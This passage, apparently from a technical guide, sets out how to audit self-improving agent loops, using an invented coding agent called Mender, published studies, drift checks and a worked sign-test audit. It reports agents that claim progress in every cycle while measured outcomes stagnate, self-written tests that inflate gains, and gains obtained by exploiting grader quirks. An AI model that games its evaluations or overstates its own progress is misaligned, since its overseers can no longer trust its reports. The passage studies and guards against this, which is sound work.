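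These self-grades usually changed in the right direction but overstated the gain about fivefold. Luck accounts for some of that, since one example in a test of seven or eight is worth about 13 points and the builder kept only versions whose self-grade had risen. The builds averaged fewer than two improvement steps, so they show how a self-written test can mislead a loop from the start but provide little evidence about gradual drift. Turning off self-improvement made no detectable difference to the final scores of the three models the researchers compared, although the margins of error were wide.

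Having a separate model judge the work may not solve the problem. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a pilot in which a user simulator, outside the agent's reach, measured the real effect of each change. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured effect was zero or negative. A strong LLM judge read the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the cycles it accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the finished work contained enough information to tell whether it had succeeded, the judge no longer mistook failures for progress.

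Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. Let *D* measure how different good and bad edits look in the evidence available to the agent, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. If a gate uses only that evidence, rejects a fraction α of good edits and accepts a fraction β of bad ones, then

α + β ≥ 1 − *D*.

With *D* = 0.2, at least one of the two error rates must be 40% or more, however carefully the gate weighs the evidence. Lowering this limit requires evidence that separates good edits from bad ones more clearly, such as the result of a test the agent did not write.

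### Mistakes that later edits inherit

Many agents save lessons from their attempts as short written instructions, called skills, and read them before later attempts. If an agent writes new skills while reading the old ones, it can copy an old mistake into a new skill.

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed such an agent for five rounds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Its success rate rose from 48% in the first round to 62% in the third, then fell to 50% in the fifth. Over the same five rounds, its pool grew from 35 skills to 179. The researchers identified eight harmful skills, but deleting them recovered only 1.7 points. Deleting every skill derived from those eight recovered another 5.0, leaving the agent 5.6 points below its peak. In one case, a skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git had led to two more, on merging and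 rebasing, and the agent kept using these after the original was deleted.

Shang and colleagues overstate the problem when they call this contamination irreversible. The loop only ever added skills, so deleting the 74 added after round three would restore the pool that scored 62%. It would be harder to remove the bad skills without losing good ones written since. The 5.6-point loss is also uncertain, because it amounts to fewer than three of the 50 tasks, and the peak was the highest of five noisy results, so some decline after it was likely anyway. On 200 tasks from another command-line benchmark, the pool of 179 skills still raised the success rate from 57.5% to 65.5%.

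In a second version of the loop, each skill had to pass several checks before the agent could use it, including a trial on 14 separate tasks. This version kept 37 skills and reached 72% on the 50 tasks. On 25 tasks withheld from the search, these skills raised the success rate from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks.

Saved text can also become a burden even when it contains no mistakes. *SkillZip* (2026) found that the skills of self-improving agents grew to about 5.2 times their original length in five rounds across three benchmarks. Much of the added text was repeated rules, overlapping procedures and increasingly narrow exceptions, all of which the agent has to read every time it uses the skill.

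### Small losses that add up

Useful repairs can also combine into a harmful procedure. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and had a model revise it after failures on complex ones. The model often added a step to validate the agent's output. One such step can stop a small error from ruining a long task, but after many had been added, the workflow rejected valid actions that looked slightly unusual and sometimes stopped before finishing tasks it could have completed.

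With GPT-5.1 making the revisions, the final workflow completed 41.8% of the simple tasks. In a second run, the model received reminders of the original workflow's main goals and output rules, and the final workflow completed 52.8%. These figures compare two finished workflows, so they don't show how much the first one lost during revision. Yu and colleagues interpret the difference as capability erosion, in which adapting to new tasks damages earlier skills. However, the second workflow also did better on the complex tasks, completing 33.4% against the first's 23.9%. The first workflow's extra validation apparently brought no compensating gain on the complex tasks, which looks more like drift than ordinary forgetting.

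Losses can accumulate even when every accepted edit really does raise the measured score. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this with a simple construction. There are 2*k* tasks and a time limit. The timed score counts the tasks a program solves within the limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it solves eventually. After *i* rounds, the program does the following:

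- It solves the first *i* tasks immediately.
- It solves the next 2*k* − 2*i* tasks, but only after the time limit has passed.
- It fails the last *i* tasks.

The timed score is therefore *i*, and the true score is *i* + (2*k* − 2*i*) = 2*k* − *i*. In each round, the program becomes fast on one slow task and stops solving another, so the timed score rises by one and the true score falls by one. After *k* rounds, the timed score has risen from 0 to *k* and the true score has fallen from 2*k* to *k*. With 100 tasks, the program at first solves all 100, but too slowly to count toward the timed score, and in the end solves 50 quickly.

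A gate that accepts only real gains in the timed score would accept every one of these edits, even with no cheating or measurement error. The proof shows that such a sequence is possible, but not how often it occurs. Mender stops each attempt after 30 turns, so something similar could happen if an edit sped up easy repairs by skipping the investigation that difficult ones need.

Moser and colleagues recommend re-testing from time to time with a larger time budget. The re-test has to include the original scaffold, because by the last round of the construction, the current program has no slow successes left and scores *k* with or without the time limit. The loss is visible only by comparison with the original program, which scores 2*k* without the limit. It is an open question how fast such drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the re-testing schedule.

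Some acceptance rules deliberately permit small losses. SEAL accepts a candidate that scores slightly below the incumbent, to allow for noise. If the permitted loss were 5%, ten such losses in a row could reduce the score by 40%. RRSI avoids this by comparing each candidate with the best version so far.

### How far the evidence goes

Nobody has yet shown the strongest form of self-referential drift, in which an agent starts with a real task and, over many rounds, comes to work mainly on itself. The experiments on self-written tests and skill pools each show one mechanism that could contribute to it, but they ran for ten rounds or fewer.

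Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, uses "long-cycle drift" for a slow decline with several causes, including forgetting. Jiang notes that existing loops run for only a few rounds, and so infers the mechanisms from single runs and other kinds of training. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which surveys whether safe behaviour survives self-improvement, finds that no study has established how common drift is when no attacker is involved. It recommends testing for such drift separately and tracing any decline to a particular stage, such as the choice of updates or their later use.

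*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) had agents learn from 800 household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator that they had previously failed. In some set-ups, the agents later solved some of these tasks while their results on held-out tasks levelled off or fell. Either drift or overfitting could produce this pattern, so success rates alone cannot distinguish them in longer runs either.

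The closest thing to a direct report of drift is a case that Park and Choi describe as the motivation for their pilot. An agent in real use ran for 61 cycles over six weeks and judged its own progress. It accepted every cycle it evaluated, while the outcomes it was meant to improve stagnated. When an outside program began to judge those outcomes instead, the agent's behaviour changed. But the original scoring rule had counted analysis as progress from the start, so the agent was doing what the rule rewarded. This is also a single case without a control.

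Agents without a task often study themselves. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each for ten cycles, telling them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs the agent invented projects, in four it ran experiments on its own thought processes, and in seven it reflected on its own nature. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the agents that they "exist in cycles" and write private notes to themselves. This tendency might matter when instructions are vague, but the runs don't show whether it would compete with real work, because the agents had none to do.

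### Checks and alarm levels

A developer can check for drift without knowing how common it is. The table lists checks for Mender to run every ten rounds. The developers should set the alarm levels before the run begins, since they will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards.

| Check | What to compare | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded tasks | The gain over the original scaffold, with the usual wording and with new wording | The gain is at least 7 points smaller with new wording |
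| Changed names and formats | The same gain, before and after renaming files and functions and changing the layout of the report | The gain is at least 7 points smaller after the changes |
| Notes removed | The current scaffold with and without its accumulated notes | The score rises by at least 5 points without them |
| Work on its own process | The share of recent edits and of tokens devoted to notes, self-written tests, grades and reports | More than half of the last ten edits, or twice the token share of the first ten rounds, with no higher score on the hidden tests |
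| Original scaffold | The current and original scaffolds, both with twice the usual turn limit | The gain is at least 5 points below the best gain at an earlier check |

The levels in points assume that Mender's 200 evolve and selection tasks are available and that any two versions disagree on 13% of them, as in the first round. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the difference between two gains about 3.6, so each alarm level is roughly two standard errors. The levels for edits and tokens are judgement calls. Running four statistical checks four times during a 40-round run makes 16 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in three, so the developers should repeat a failed check before acting on it.

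**Rewording** changes a task's description but keeps its meaning and its hidden tests. A report that "parse_offset rejects +0530" might become a complaint that customers in India can't import their calendars, followed by the same example. A person should confirm that the new version neither gives away the solution nor leaves out anything needed to find it. Because the bugs are the same, a memorised repair may still work, so this check can't replace a test on fresh tasks.

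Changing **names and formats** is a harder test for memorised repairs. An instruction tied to "parse_offset" stops working when the function has another name. Renaming can also prevent the model from recalling a published fix from its training data, which would lower the scores of both scaffolds. The table therefore compares the current scaffold's gains over the original instead of its scores alone.

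The developers can also change what a report asks for while keeping its wording almost the same. In 20 of the reports, they might reverse one requirement, for example by asking the library to reject offsets without a colon, and adjust the hidden tests to match. If the current scaffold makes the familiar repair more often than the original scaffold does, its procedures have probably begun to override the request.

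**Removing the notes** shows whether they help as a whole. If the score stays the same without them, the developers may as well delete them and save the tokens. If it falls, some of the notes are useful, though others may still be harmful. Experience with skill pools suggests that the developers should save the complete set of notes after every round and record which older notes the agent had read when it wrote each new one. Shang and colleagues point out that existing skill libraries do not record this, so nobody can trace what a bad skill has influenced.

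A growing share of **tokens spent on the agent's own process** is only a warning sign. The agent that Shang and colleagues restricted to 37 tested skills used 0.94 million tokens per attempt, up from 0.35 million at the start, but solved more tasks. The alarm therefore goes off only if the hidden-test score has also not risen. Repeating a task gives further evidence, because an agent with useful notes should need fewer tokens for familiar work. In *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), two agent frameworks repeated the same task. One reduced its token use by about 68%. The other barely reduced it, and used more when unrelated tasks came in between.

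Comparing against the original scaffold can detect losses that are too small to notice in any single round. The developers should score this comparison with the hidden tests, never with the agent's own checklist. The longer turn limit allows for successes that take more turns than the usual limit permits.

No single check would catch every kind of drift. In the invented history, rewording the reports would probably reveal nothing, because Mender's checklist is equally misleading however the reports are worded. The comparison with the original scaffold would reveal the problem by round 30, when a lead of four bugs over the original had become a deficit of five. The share of tokens would also reveal it by then.

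The results of the drift checks should go to the developers and the query ledger, but not to the proposer, which could otherwise learn to satisfy the checks. The checks should not use the sealed audit tasks, because an alarm leads to a decision about the scaffold. If a repeated check confirms an alarm, the safest response is to restore the last scaffold version that passed, along with its notes from that time. The developers can then resubmit the later edits to the loop one at a time and use the hidden tests to decide which to keep.

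## Running and reporting the final audit

A final audit compares the finished scaffold with the original on sealed tasks. Suppose Mender's developers have run the loop again for 40 rounds, with 100 selection tasks and 150 sealed ones. The score on the selection set has risen by 14 points, and they want to know how much of that gain their users will see.

### Before anyone opens the audit set

The developers first write down their claim that, on new bug reports from projects Mender already serves, the evolved scaffold solves more bugs than the original with the same model and the same limit of 30 turns. They also write down the smallest gain that matters, which they set at 5 points because the evolved scaffold uses about twice as many tokens per task. Finally, they commit to a one-sided sign test at the 5% level, three attempts per task, and a rule for rerunning attempts that crash for technical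 reasons.

They then freeze the scaffold, including its saved notes, the model version and all settings. Mender has to start every audit attempt from the same notes. If it kept saving lessons during the audit, the agent on the last task would differ from the agent on the first.

The query ledger should show that no audit result has influenced the scaffold, and a search of the run's files is a useful second check. *FreeEvolve* (2026) fixed the split before the search began, then checked the loop's working directory for the names of held-out tasks and found no attempt to access them. This check can't detect a paraphrased task or a result that a developer remembers.

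The developers should also check that the audit set is large enough. The selection tasks are no longer held out, so the developers can run the original and frozen scaffolds on them to see how often the two disagree. In this example they skip the check. After 40 rounds of edits, the scaffolds turn out to disagree on 25% of the audit tasks, up from 13% for Mender's first edit. At that rate, the earlier formula puts the smallest gain that 150 tasks can reliably detect at 10 points instead of 7. Detecting a 5-point gain would have required about 620 tasks.

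Some published audit sets are far smaller. *RSIHub* (2026), a framework for comparing evolution methods, seals 20 tasks from one benchmark and 27 from another, with one attempt at each. On 20 tasks, the smallest gain that can pass the sign test is five wins and no losses, or 25 percentage points.

### Running the scaffolds

Each scaffold attempts each of the 150 tasks three times, and a task counts as solved if at least two attempts pass. The developers alternate between the scaffolds so that a slow server or a change at the model's provider affects both equally.

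Auditors can't reuse the winning version's development score, because it may have been lucky. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) rescored every version from several Terminal-Bench runs of two self-improvement methods, using the same validation tasks as the original runs. Those runs had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on rescoring the changes were between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

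Single runs are noisy even without such selection. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, in which single-run success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. According to a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of that benchmark's 500 tasks, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

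Repeating attempts helps only up to a point. When a test averages *r* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the variance of the measured gain is

(*v*_task + *v*_run / *r*) / *n*,

where *v*_task reflects how much the true gain differs between tasks and *v*_run the noise of single attempts. Extra attempts shrink only the second part. For the same total number of attempts, a test with more tasks is therefore more precise.

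A third set of runs gives the original scaffold as many tokens per task as the evolved one. The original scaffold makes two attempts, and the model picks one without seeing the hidden tests. This baseline is necessary because extra attempts can improve results more than evolving the scaffold does, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench.

### Analysing the results once

The original scaffold solves 75 of the 150 tasks and the evolved one solves 85, a gain of 6.7 points.

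| | Evolved scaffold solves | Evolved scaffold fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original scaffold solves** | 61 | 14 |
| **Original scaffold fails** | 24 | 51 |

The evolved scaffold won 24 of the 38 discordant tasks, so the sign test gives

*p* = [C(38, 24) + C(38, 25) + … + C(38, 38)] / 2³⁸ = 0.0717,

where C(38, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 38. This is above the 5% limit. With 25 wins and 13 losses, *p* would have been 3.6%.

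Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact test too conservative and favour a "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here it gives 5.4%, also above the limit. Even if that figure had been below the limit, the developers could not have switched to this version after seeing the results.

An approximate 95% interval for the gain, with *n*₊ wins and *n*₋ losses on *n* tasks, is

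(*n*₊ − *n*₋)/*n* ± 1.96 × √( *n*₊ + *n*₋ − (*n*₊ − *n*₋)²/*n* ) / *n*,

which runs from −1.3 to 14.7 points. The developers can therefore report that the evolved scaffold solved 6.7 points more of the sealed tasks, with this interval, and that the audit did not establish an improvement at the level they had chosen.

The edits may still have helped, since the interval includes the 5 points that the developers cared about and even the full 14 points from development. The result also doesn't show that the scaffold overfitted. The optimism gap is 7.3 points, but its standard error is about 6 points if the scaffolds disagree equally often on the 100 selection tasks.

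The evolved scaffold's advantage is less clear against the equal-budget baseline, in which the original scaffold gets two attempts per task and solves 81 tasks. The evolved scaffold solves 19 tasks that this baseline fails, and fails 15 that it solves. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the evolved scaffold would occur by chance 30% of the time. The developers therefore have no good evidence that 40 rounds of editing achieved more than a second attempt would have.

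### How a second look spends the set

Suppose a developer now reads the transcripts of the 14 lost tasks. In two of them, Mender ran out of turns just before finishing, so the developer raises the limit to 40 turns and repeats the audit. The evolved scaffold now solves both tasks, and no other result changes. With 24 wins and 12 losses, *p* falls to 3.3%. Fixing only one lost task would have lowered *p* to 4.9%, still under the 5% threshold.

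The new limit may well be a good idea, but this test can't show that. The developers chose the edit because of those two tasks, so the tasks were no longer equally likely to go either way. The edit also breaks the terms of the claim, which fixed the limit at 30 turns. All 150 tasks are now development data for Mender. The developers should still report the first result, which remains valid for the frozen version.

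Adding fresh tasks only because the first result was close is a milder form of the same mistake. If the developers test at the 5% level after 150 tasks and again after 300, a scaffold with no real gain will pass about 8% of the time. They can avoid this by planning both tests beforehand and running each at the 2.5% level. The edited scaffold, however, needs an entirely new audit set. If its true gain is 6.7 points, about 350 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Collecting that many tasks would take 14 months at 25 new bug reports a month.

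### What each comparison can establish

The claim determines which comparisons an audit needs.

| Comparison | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original and evolved scaffolds on sealed tasks | Whether this scaffold is better on this population | What caused the gain, and whether another run would repeat it |
| Evolved scaffold and equal-budget baseline | Whether the edits beat extra attempts at the same cost per task | Whether the gain repays the cost of the search |
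| Several complete runs of the loop, each with an audit | How reliably the loop produces gains | Whether the proposer improves over time |
| Earlier and later proposers, both starting from the same scaffold | Whether the later proposer is better from that starting point | Whether its advantage keeps growing |

Claims about a method are much more expensive to test than claims about one scaffold. Zeng and colleagues ran seven evolution methods on four benchmarks, 1,030 runs in all. They separated σ², the variance from rescoring the same scaffold, from τ², the variance in true quality between scaffolds from different runs. A test of one scaffold has to overcome only σ². To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two methods, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need about

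*N* = 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

full runs of each. The median lead over the strongest competitor in nine published papers was 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size would take about 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. With one run each of four methods, the truly best one came out on top on Terminal-Bench only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

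### New tasks, another benchmark and another model

Running the agent on new tasks from the same population tests for scaffold overfitting. Running it on another benchmark tests whether the edits help with a different kind of work, and running it with another model tests whether they depend on the behavior of the model used in the search. An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Mender's rule about running the project's tests might help on new bugs but be useless to a model that always runs them anyway. A list of facts about one project's build system might help every model on that project but be useless on other projects.

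*DarwinX* (2026) orders its tests by their distance from the tasks that guided the search, starting with those tasks themselves. A failure on a distant benchmark doesn't prove overfitting. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, points out that experience from training may not help on unrelated tasks, so test tasks should be new but related to the training tasks.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a coding agent, the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose success rate rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used in its search. The same scaffold gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. Overfitting could explain the smaller gains, but so could harder tasks or a different kind of work. Testing the scaffold on fresh tasks from the first benchmark would help separate these explanations.

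Success on new tasks can also be misleading if the grader is flawed. Zeng and colleagues examined 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains of more than 3 points. Adding one sentence to the original scaffold's instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain, typically by exploiting a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the evaluations that allowed such shortcuts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Testing on sealed tasks with the unrepaired grader would probably have reproduced the original gains.

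An LLM judge causes similar trouble if it both guides the search and scores the audit. Chen and colleagues show that, on average,

audited gain − true gain = λ × (increase in the development judge's bias towards the agent's work),

where λ measures how far the audit's grader shares that bias. It is 0 if the grader's errors are unrelated to the judge's and 1 if the same judge does both jobs in the same way. In one study they cite, a judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Mender's hidden tests avoid this problem because they run the code.

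### What published studies leave out

Chen and colleagues also counted how often studies carry out the parts of an audit. They searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, up to 17 October 2026, for "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 173 papers. Of these, 114 described a working loop, evaluated its results and claimed an improvement. The main figures cover the 90 that called their own system recursive self-improvement. The count did not exclude studies whose loops failed.

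An LLM-based assistant read the full texts and proposed the codes. A person who had not seen its codes then coded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174.

| Part of the audit | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
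| An uncertainty estimate for the main result | 46 of 90 (51%) |
| A baseline with a matched budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| At least two audited runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A control run without useful feedback | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Earlier and later improvers compared from the same start with a matched budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver (15%) |

The 60% for independent tasks is probably too high, because the LLM coded this item generously. In the human-checked sample, the figure was 45%, and only 14% reported two or more audited runs. The census covers only papers that use a particular phrase, and a missing control doesn't mean that a loop failed. But 20 better-known studies, 18 of them from outside the search, showed much the same pattern: 25% had audited reruns and 20% had matched budgets.

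Some papers omit a separate final test for practical reasons. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) uses the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for its search and final evaluation, on the grounds that a separate split would weaken the search too much. That can be a sensible way to build an agent, but the resulting score is a development score.

More money would not fix the problem in the last row of the table. The improver is the part of a system that proposes changes, such as Mender's proposer. In some systems, it also changes during the run. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 make some related comparison, but most let the improver and the agent change together. Suppose any improver can add 10 points to scaffold A and 80 to scaffold B. An early improver that worked on A and a later one that worked on B would seem 70 points apart, although they are equally good.

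Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a swap test, in which both improvers start from the same scaffold with the same budget. In one of the four studies that ran this test, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. A similar test of another system, AIDE², produced scores of 0.780 and 0.782, and its researchers called the result inconclusive.

### Who runs the audit

As with the evaluation service, someone outside the project should run the audit and report the result whatever it is. An outsider has less reason to pick the best run after seeing the results, a practice that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against.

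Outside reviewers can assess a written argument as well as a score. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR published an account of its review process and committed to issuing another review if later changes to the report materially affected its opinion.

### When a changed scaffold needs a new assessment

An audit covers only the frozen version, but a loop that stays in use keeps producing new versions. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that changes to the scaffold should trigger re-assessment even when the model's weights stay the same. It notes that leading AI companies already test models with strong scaffolds but mostly tie new assessments to training. Google DeepMind's framework refers to the completion of a post-training run, and Anthropic's refers to a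 fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. OpenAI's framework also covers agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier.

The argument starts from a score with a maximum. If a score can't exceed 100%, all future gains together can't exceed the room that is left, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then make two assumptions:

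- Rewriting the scaffold can bring new solutions within reach while the weights stay fixed. For example, an agent might write a debugging script that lets it check repairs it could not check before.
- For any given weights, there is a best score that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

If both hold, frozen weights limit how capable the agent can become but do not guarantee that it improves steadily. Its abilities could jump between two assessments without any training event to prompt another assessment.

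The paper's data don't test either assumption. In its benchmark experiment, two Claude models had four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs. The average gain per round in the share of tests passed fell from 9.7 to 3.3 percentage points for the weaker model and from 15.6 to 2.9 for the stronger one. This average includes tasks the agent had already solved, where no further gain was possible. The researchers also never added new capabilities to the scaffold, so the experiment can't show what adding them would do. In 401 AI-assisted programming sessions, the amount of code changed usually fell as the session went on, but it fell similarly in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools.

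Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and propose a better experiment, which they did not run. It would hold the model fixed, add capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, and count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts.

Agents benefited from writing their own tools in ARC-AGI-3 games, which suggests that the first assumption holds for some kinds of work. The equal-budget comparison on Terminal-Bench gave no evidence for it. However, the case for re-assessment doesn't depend on this assumption. If a new scaffold raised the success rate on a dangerous task from 10% to 60%, the risk would increase even though the agent could already do the task occasionally.

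Fully assessing the agent after every edit would be impractical, especially because scaffold updates are typically faster and easier to reverse than model updates, as Ren and colleagues note. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging each change by how it affects what the agent is authorized to do. Under this approach, giving Mender network access would require a full review, while rewording a prompt might not.

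A new assessment may also be necessary when the scaffold hasn't changed. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls for continual validation because tasks and evaluators change too. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories whose models pose systemic risk must set out evaluation triggers before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They could include scaffold changes among those triggers.

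Mender's developers have only enough tasks to fill a 150-task audit set twice a year. They could save those audits for major releases, run regression tests after every promotion, and separately review any change to the agent's tools or permissions.

### A checklist for published claims

| Question | If the answer is no or missing |
|---|---|
| Does the claim name the task population and the model? | Apply it only to the tasks and model in the test |
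| Did the final tasks stay out of every choice, including the choice of version? | Treat the gain as a development result |
| Did the original scaffold attempt the same tasks under the same conditions? | Other differences may explain the gain |
| Does the paper give an interval, or the numbers of tasks won and lost? | Estimate the noise from the number of tasks and attempts |
| Did the original scaffold get an equal budget? | Extra computation may explain the gain |
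| Is the final grader independent of the one that guided the search? | The gain may reflect a shared bias or shortcut |
| Did the researchers run and audit the whole loop more than once? | Treat the result as evidence about one scaffold, not the method |
| If the paper claims a better improver, did both versions start from the same scaffold with the same budget? | Treat that claim as untested |
| Does the paper disclose every look at the final tasks and any edits that followed? | Don't assume that the tasks were still sealed |
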